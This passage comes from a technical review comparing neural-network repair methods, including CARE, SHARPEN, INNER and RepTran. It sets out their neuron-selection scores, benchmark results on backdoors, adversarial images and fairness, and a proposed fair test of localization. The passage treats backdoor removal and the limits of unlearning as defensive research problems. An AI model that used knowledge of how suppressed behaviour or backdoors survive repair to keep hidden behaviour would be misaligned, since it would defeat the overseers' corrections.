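The two studies are therefore compatible. The location seems to matter little when the test is the model's output immediately after unlearning, but it may matter more when someone tries to restore the old behaviour. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also suggests this. It reports that existing methods barely change the weight vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress them while the model is running. Ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

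The better kind of repair depends on the failure. Overriding may be enough for an aircraft controller that nobody will retrain, provided it eliminates the unsafe advice over the whole range of inputs. Overriding is a poor way to delete private data from a model that other people can download and fine-tune, and the same concern applies to a backdoor in such a model. Removing the source can also break correct behaviour that relies on it. In the chain, for example, halving the weight into h1 is wrong whenever users need z to be 2x.

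### Searching for repair sites directly

A repairer can also look for neurons that could fix a failure, regardless of where it came from. VeRe, a method presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2024, does this with formal verification. It calculates bounds on the network's behaviour and uses them to estimate how much adjusting each neuron could help, which avoids CARE's problem of choosing one value b for an intervention. But any estimate that varies only a neuron's activation would overlook h2 in the network with 100 inputs, as ablation does.

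Gu, Zhang and colleagues consider the outgoing weights themselves in *Mind the Gaps* (2026). They repair language models that write code for outdated versions of software libraries, for example by passing a parameter that a newer version has removed. At each point where the model goes wrong, it gives some wrong token (a word or part of a word) a higher logit than the right one. The repair has to increase the right token's lead, which is its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

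Let k be a neuron's activation at that point, w its vector of outgoing weights, and c the direction in the hidden state that favours the right token. The final normalization divides by a scale s. If the later layers don't react, then

current contribution to the lead = k (c · w) / s

gain from changing w by Δw = k (c · Δw) / s

The current contribution is what the lead would lose directly if we set the neuron to zero. It depends on both the activation and the present weights. The possible gain depends on the activation but not on the present weights, because the repair is going to change them. Take two neurons with s = 1:

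| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation k | 0.5 | 5 |
| Present weight along c | 4 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the lead | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight change needed to raise the lead by 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Ablation would rank neuron A first, because ablating A has four times the effect of ablating neuron B. But adjusting B can make the same correction with a change one-tenth as large.

Gu and colleagues use the term *carrier* for a neuron whose outgoing weights are changed in a repair. To find the best carriers, they allowed every neuron in the selected layers to change, calculated the smallest weighted change that corrects all the wrong tokens, and ranked the neurons by how much they contributed to it. They compared this ranking with one based on the size of each neuron's current contribution. The two rankings were moderately correlated, between 0.37 and 0.53 across three models and two programming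 languages. But the sets of top neurons shared only 15% to 20% of their combined members, and no more than 29% in any of 1,332 cases. Unrelated sets would have shared about 2%.

A neuron's effect on a failure is therefore some indication of its usefulness for repair, but ranking neurons by this effect often puts the wrong ones at the top, where the choice matters. The best carriers in this comparison depend on one repair formula, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge is a reference rather than a ground truth. Another way of changing the weights might favour other neurons.

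A repair can still work if it misses the best carriers. The corrections impose far fewer conditions than there are weights to adjust, so many sets of neurons can satisfy them. Gu and colleagues select neurons by their current contribution. They compared this method with two gradient-based scores, using the same repair formula and number of neurons. On one model, their method led to working code on 75.9% of tasks, against 53.6% and 54.5% for the gradient-based scores. On another, the differences were not significant. Their method also needed smaller changes to the weights, which probably helps because the formula ignores how later layers react and becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

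The formula also protects unrelated behaviour. It gives each neuron a weight of 1 divided by its average squared activation on other prompts, so a neuron that is active everywhere carries little of the repair. For one wrong token, a neuron's share of the correction is then proportional to

k² on the failing input / average k² on other inputs

This ratio is high for neurons that are active during the failure and mostly inactive otherwise, as are suspiciousness scores such as Ochiai. In the network with 100 inputs, h1 has an activation of 2 on the failing inputs and an average squared activation of 0.375 on the passing ones, so its ratio is about 11. The ratio for h2 is infinite because h2 is zero on every passing input. h2 also had a perfect Ochiai score, although it had no effect on the failure.

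A suspiciousness score can help identify good neurons to repair even if it is a poor guide to what caused the failure, as long as the repair changes a neuron's outgoing weights and the neuron's output can reach the failure score. A repair that changes a neuron's incoming weights can act only through its existing outgoing weights, so the neuron's effect under intervention matters in that case.

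## Repair methods compared on common benchmarks

CARE's developers ran the tests of CARE described so far, mostly on small networks. Other groups have since tested it alongside newer methods on their own networks. In those tests, CARE removed nearly all of some backdoors, but it achieved almost nothing on one large network after 11 hours of computing.

### Sixteen methods on five image datasets

You et al. compared six methods that retrain the whole model, two that change a layer, and eight that change selected neurons, including CARE. The task was to correct ordinary misclassifications by five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers. They used half of each original test set for repair and the other half for the final scores, and chose which version of each repaired network to keep using a separate validation set. They ran each method three times on each network with the method's recommended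 settings.

These are the results for CARE:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Failures repaired | Inputs broken | Change in accuracy (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.90% | 12% to 14% | 0.61% | −0.3 | 4 minutes |
| UTKface (faces) | 90.33% | 12% to 14% | 1.82% | −0.5 to −0.6 | 11 hours |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 86.22% | 1.16% | 0.35% | −0.2 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR10S (objects, some without colour) | 65.54% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.0 | 12 minutes |
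| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 71.70% | under 0.34% | 0.00% | 0.0 | 65 hours |

Repairs are a percentage of the misclassified images, and breaks are a percentage of all test images, so

change in accuracy = error rate × repair rate − break rate

For CIFAR10 this is 13.78% × 1.16% − 0.35%, or −0.19 points. CARE corrected about 8 of the 689 misclassified images and caused about 18 others to be misclassified.

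Repairing the 689 CIFAR10 errors is harder than the tasks CARE was built for. Every failing input in a backdoor attack has the same trigger, so a few neurons may be involved in all the failures. The CIFAR10 errors involve ten kinds of object and probably have many different causes, so a neuron's effects on them can cancel out when averaged.

The other neuron methods also had trouble. Arachne scores each weight by its influence on the output and by the gradient of the loss. I-REPAIR uses gradients to find weights that matter more on failing inputs than on passing ones, and GenMuNN uses suspiciousness scores. Here is how the four methods did on CIFAR10:

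| Method | Chooses by | Changes weights by | Failures repaired | Inputs broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | intervention | particle swarm | 1.16% | 0.35% | −0.2 |
| Arachne | influence and gradient | differential evolution | 5.42% | 0.75% | 0.0 |
| I-REPAIR | gradient | gradient descent | 19.59% | 7.36% | −4.7 |
| GenMuNN | suspiciousness score | genetic mutation | 0% | 0.00% | 0.0 |

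This table compares whole repair methods, so it can't show whether interventions, gradients or correlation are best for choosing what to repair. Arachne and I-REPAIR both use gradients to choose weights, yet I-REPAIR repaired almost four times as many failures and broke ten times as many inputs. They differ most obviously in how they change the weights. GenMuNN repaired nothing on four of the five datasets, but it strictly limits the size of its mutations, so this result is weak evidence about its choice of neurons.

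On the other datasets, Arachne repaired 12.70% of the failures on MNIST, 4.29% on CIFAR10S and 0.34% on ImageNet. Over all five datasets, a significance test placed CARE and Arachne in the same group for both repairs and breaks, but put CARE one group lower for accuracy. CARE's causal selection therefore had no visible advantage, but the study could not have clearly shown one, because each of these methods uses a different optimizer.

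### Averages for whole-model, layer and neuron methods

You and colleagues also averaged the results by the part of the network that each method changes:

| Methods | Relative change in accuracy | Failures repaired | Inputs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The study's explanation is that neurons work together. Retraining adjusts all of them at once and preserves this coordination, whereas changing a few neurons can disrupt it and overfit the repair to the failing inputs. This is plausible because neurons can interact strongly, but the study did not test it.

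The size of the change is another possible explanation. Methods that made larger changes to the network generally repaired more failures and broke more inputs, both within the neuron family and between families. The whole-model methods also had access to far more data, since most of them retrain on the original training set or an enlarged version of it.

The averages also make the whole-model methods look better than they are. In 5 of the 30 combinations of a whole-model method and a dataset, accuracy fell by more than 10%. You et al. marked these networks as corrupted and gave them no scores, so the averages presumably exclude them. None of the neuron methods reduced accuracy this much, but I-REPAIR's large losses pull down their average.

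Even so, a user who has the resources to retrain the model should probably try that first. Only 11 of the 63 scored results repaired more than 5% of the failures without losing accuracy, and 10 of those 11 came from whole-model methods. These methods vary widely in running time; on CIFAR10, one took 13 minutes and another took 227 hours.

### SHARPEN and the clean network it needs

SHARPEN, a 2026 method from Sun and colleagues (a different team from CARE's), searches for neurons whose contributions differ between a faulty network and a clean one. For a backdoor, it compares the network before and after the attack, using the same image with the trigger for both.

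The contributions come from Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. It compares each activation with a reference computed from benign images. It then treats each nonlinear function as a straight line between the reference and the actual value, and works backwards from the output to divide the output's change among the neurons. One backward pass is enough. If S(j) is the contribution of neuron j, then

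score of neuron j = | S(j) in the faulty network − S(j) in the clean network |

A layer's score is the average of its neurons' scores. SHARPEN first picks the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring neurons within them.

This avoids two of the mistakes described earlier. A neuron with no outgoing weight contributes nothing in either network, so it scores zero even if its activity looks suspicious. Saturation is less of a problem than for an ordinary gradient because the straight line covers the whole range from the reference to the actual value.

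But the score cannot distinguish a faulty neuron from one that only passes on the error. Suppose the clean network computes h1 = x, h2 = h1 and y = h2, and the faulty one differs only in computing h1 = 2x. At x = 1, with a reference of zero, the contributions of h1 and h2 both rise from 1 to 2. Both neurons therefore score 1, although only the weight into h1 has changed. Someone with both networks could find that weight by subtracting one network's weights from the other's.

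SHARPEN's need for a clean network is also a practical problem. If the owner of a backdoored classifier still has the version from before the attack, the simplest repair is to go back to it. SHARPEN is then useful only if the later training also taught the network something worth keeping. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes over the data and then for 10 more with backdoored images added, so a clean version was always available. CARE repairs networks without one. For fairness, it is unclear what would count as the clean version of a network that was biased from the start.

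### A search that learns which weights to change together

To change the weights, SHARPEN uses an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. It draws a group of candidate changes from a normal distribution,

δ ~ N( m, σ²C )

where δ lists the change to each selected weight, m is the centre of the search, σ is the step size and C is a covariance matrix. After testing the candidates, it moves m towards the best ones and updates σ and C.

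The search uses the matrix C to learn how weights depend on each other. Suppose that lowering two weights by the same amount removes a failure, but lowering only one of them causes failures on inputs that passed before. The best candidates will be those that lower both, so the search updates C to make the two weights more likely to change together, and later candidates mostly lower both. Sun and colleagues argue that particle swarms often handle such coupled weights poorly.

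The search minimizes a weighted sum of the remaining misbehaviour, the loss of accuracy, the distance between activations on failing and benign inputs, and the squared size of the change.

Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on three kinds of backdoor in each of three networks. They compared it with CARE and with INNER, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, introduced. INNER uses a probe to estimate each neuron's contribution to the failure. In this table, each cell gives the average reduction in the attack's success rate, followed by the average change in accuracy:

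| Network | CARE | INNER | SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, objects | 97.9%, −5.8% | 90.4%, −8.0% | 98.7%, −1.0% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 94.4%, −4.3% | 89.3%, +4.7% | 100.0%, +4.7% |
| VGG16, larger images of objects | 0.8%, −2.2% | 80.5%, −5.1% | 91.9%, −5.3% |

CARE removed backdoors well from the first two networks, though accuracy fell more than its developers had reported. It failed on VGG16, where it took more than nine hours to choose neurons and another hour and a half to search for weights, while SHARPEN finished the whole repair in about three minutes.

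Sun and colleagues score each repair by subtracting the change in the attack's success from the change in accuracy. By this score, SHARPEN beat the best competing method on backdoors by 10.56 points on ResNet18, where that method was INNER, and by between 3 and 5 points on the other two networks. One of the INNER results behind the 10.56-point margin looks wrong. It has INNER raising accuracy by 19.86% on a network that was already 86.89% accurate, which would bring it above 100%. A correction would probably widen SHARPEN's lead. SHARPEN did badly on one VGG16 backdoor, where it lost 11.3% of accuracy.

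The second task was to defend against adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a misclassification. CARE came second, 5.78 points behind SHARPEN and ahead of five other methods. It reduced the attack's success by 90.1% on one network and 96.2% on the other, while accuracy fell by about 2% on each.

On fairness, the closest competitor to SHARPEN was IDNN, which freezes the outputs of faulty neurons instead of changing their weights. IDNN reduced unfairness by 68.4% on average, compared with 78.1% for SHARPEN, and lost about twice as much accuracy. However, it did better than SHARPEN on gender in the census network. The other three methods, including CARE, averaged reductions of between 15% and 44%.

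These margins compare complete tools, so the search could be responsible for them. Sun and colleagues did run a separate test of localization, in which they repaired SHARPEN's top neurons, the same number of random neurons, and the neurons with the lowest scores:

| Task | Top neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial images, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
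| Racial bias, census network | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

The figures are reductions in misbehaviour. Accuracy fell by at most about 3% in each of the nine repairs, so damage to the network does not explain the differences. For VGG13, whether the repair worked evidently depended on the choice of neurons. But Sun and colleagues do not say which layers the random neurons came from or how many times they drew them. SHARPEN chooses layers before neurons, so if the random neurons came from the whole network, the comparison would test both choices at once. The gap between chosen and random neurons was much narrower in the small census network, where a random neuron is more likely to help.

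When they also replaced CMA-ES with another search method, RACOS, and kept the same neurons, unfairness fell by 87.4% instead of 78.1%, but accuracy dropped more. Chen and colleagues similarly report that the neurons chosen by INNER improved the results of other repair methods. A selection of neurons is more convincing if it works with several optimizers. Neither result shows that interventions find the best neurons, because SHARPEN and INNER choose theirs in other ways.

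### Random weights from the same layer

*RepTran* has a clearer control. Its repair method for transformers changes weights in one feed-forward module, and its random baseline draws weights from the same module. The network is a 12-layer image classifier, and all the repairs are in the last layer. There are 18 failures to repair, such as confusing one particular class with another or failing to recognize one class.

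RepTran scores each of the module's 3,072 hidden neurons by multiplying two numbers, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first, VDiff, measures whether the neuron varies differently on passing and failing inputs:

VDiff(i) = | Σj | cov(hi, hj) on passing inputs | − Σj | cov(hi, hj) on failing inputs | |

The sum runs over all neurons, including neuron i, so it covers the neuron's own variance and how closely it varies with the others. The second number, MisAct, is the neuron's average activation on failing inputs. Both numbers come from recorded activity, without any intervention. For each weight, RepTran then multiplies Arachne's two scores, the weight's influence on the output and its gradient, by the score of the neuron the weight connects to. Differential evolution searches for new values for the weights with the highest resulting scores.

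RepTran changed 472 weights, which repaired 74.7% of the targeted failures in the test set and broke 1.5% of the passing inputs. Changing 472 random weights repaired 8.3% and broke 0.2%. Arachne repaired 17.1%, but its standard version selected only 11 weights on average.

The comparison is fairer when every method repairs the same number of weights. Each score in this table is the harmonic mean of the repair rate and the share of passing inputs that still pass after repair, measured on CIFAR-100. A perfect repair would score 1.

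| Weights changed | RepTran | Arachne's scores only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 |
| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 |
| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 |
| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 |

Localization clearly helped, since all the methods used the same layer and the same search. But the advantage of RepTran's neuron score over Arachne's scores disappeared as the number of weights grew. The difference in their repair rates was statistically significant in only one of eight comparisons across both datasets, the one with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. The two methods also chose largely different weights, with a median overlap of 13% of their combined selections. This layer seems to contain many good sets of weights, though a random draw seldom finds one.

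The study also tested each half of the neuron score separately, with 236 weights. Without MisAct, the repair rate fell significantly on one dataset and insignificantly on the other. The break rate also fell on the first dataset, so part of the drop in the repair rate came from a more cautious repair. Removing VDiff made no significant difference to either rate on either dataset. This result gives little reason to keep VDiff, although *RepTran* calls it complementary. VDiff's estimates may be too noisy. Each repair had only 14 to 56 failing images, and the formula adds up thousands of covariances estimated from them. Because it takes absolute values, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

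MisAct fits the earlier argument that a neuron strongly active on failing inputs can be a good repair site even if it did not cause the failure.

It is less clear that selecting weights was better than changing the whole module. Relative to RepTran, fine-tuning the entire module repaired 10% more failures, broke 20% more inputs and took 84% less time. A version that combined brief fine-tuning with a linear program repaired 5% more failures and broke 20% fewer inputs, but took 51% longer.

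### A fair test of localization

A fair test would change only the selection rule and keep the same network, failures, layers, number of weights and optimizer. Keeping the layers the same is especially important because the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of neurons. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) moved the activations of selected neurons towards their usual values on unaltered images, and kept the changes that did more good than harm. For a digit classifier under attack, changes in the first layer raised accuracy from 5% to 64%, while changes in the second and third layers raised it only to 11% and 9%. Someone comparing rules that select neurons from different layers could easily mistake such a difference for an advantage of one rule.

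The test could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data into repair, validation and test sets. Use at least one backdoor, one fairness failure and one specific kind of misclassification, on several separately trained networks. CARE's results varied from 98% to 1% between networks, so one network per failure is not enough.
2. Rank the neurons by their effect under intervention, with replacement values taken from passing inputs. Rank them again by the gradient of the same failure score, by a suspiciousness score such as Ochiai, and by average activation on failing inputs.
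3. Take the same number of neurons from each layer under every rule, and let the repair change the same number of weights.
4. Draw random selections with the same number of neurons per layer, at least 99 times. If the causal selection is no better than a random one, it has only a 1% chance of beating all 99.
5. Run the same optimizer for the same number of steps on every selection, with several random starts. Tune the weight on accuracy separately for each rule, using the validation set.
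6. Measure repairs on failing inputs that played no part in the repair, including changed versions such as a trigger of another size or thicker fog.
7. Count every passing input that breaks, and compare the repair rates at the same break rate.

The last step matters because a method can nearly always repair more failures by breaking more inputs. On CIFAR10, I-REPAIR repaired 17 times as many failures as CARE and broke 21 times as many inputs. Which would repair more if both broke 0.5% of inputs cannot be determined from these two results. Varying the weight on accuracy would produce a curve of failures repaired against inputs broken for each rule.

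The test set also needs enough images of each failure. Two of the 18 failures in *RepTran* had only 8 test images each. If the true repair rate is 75%, the standard error is 15 percentage points with 8 images and 3 with 200.

Random draws can be quick. On VGG13, SHARPEN's search took about 24 seconds per repair, so 99 draws with one random start each would take about 40 minutes. At CARE's 466 seconds per repair, they would take about 13 hours.

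Average activation on failing inputs may be the most informative baseline for judging a causal ranking. It takes one run per input and, judging by RepTran, may be a good guide to useful neurons. If a causal ranking beats random selection but not average activation, the interventions add nothing beyond what recorded activations provide. If it also only ties with a gradient ranking, forcing large changes in activation was unnecessary for that failure.

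A smaller experiment could swap the search methods of the existing tools, running CMA-ES on the neurons that CARE selects and a particle swarm on those that SHARPEN selects, with the layers and the number of weights kept equal. Including each tool's usual combination would give four results per network. If repairing CARE's neurons with CMA-ES worked as well as repairing SHARPEN's, the search method would account for SHARPEN's lead.
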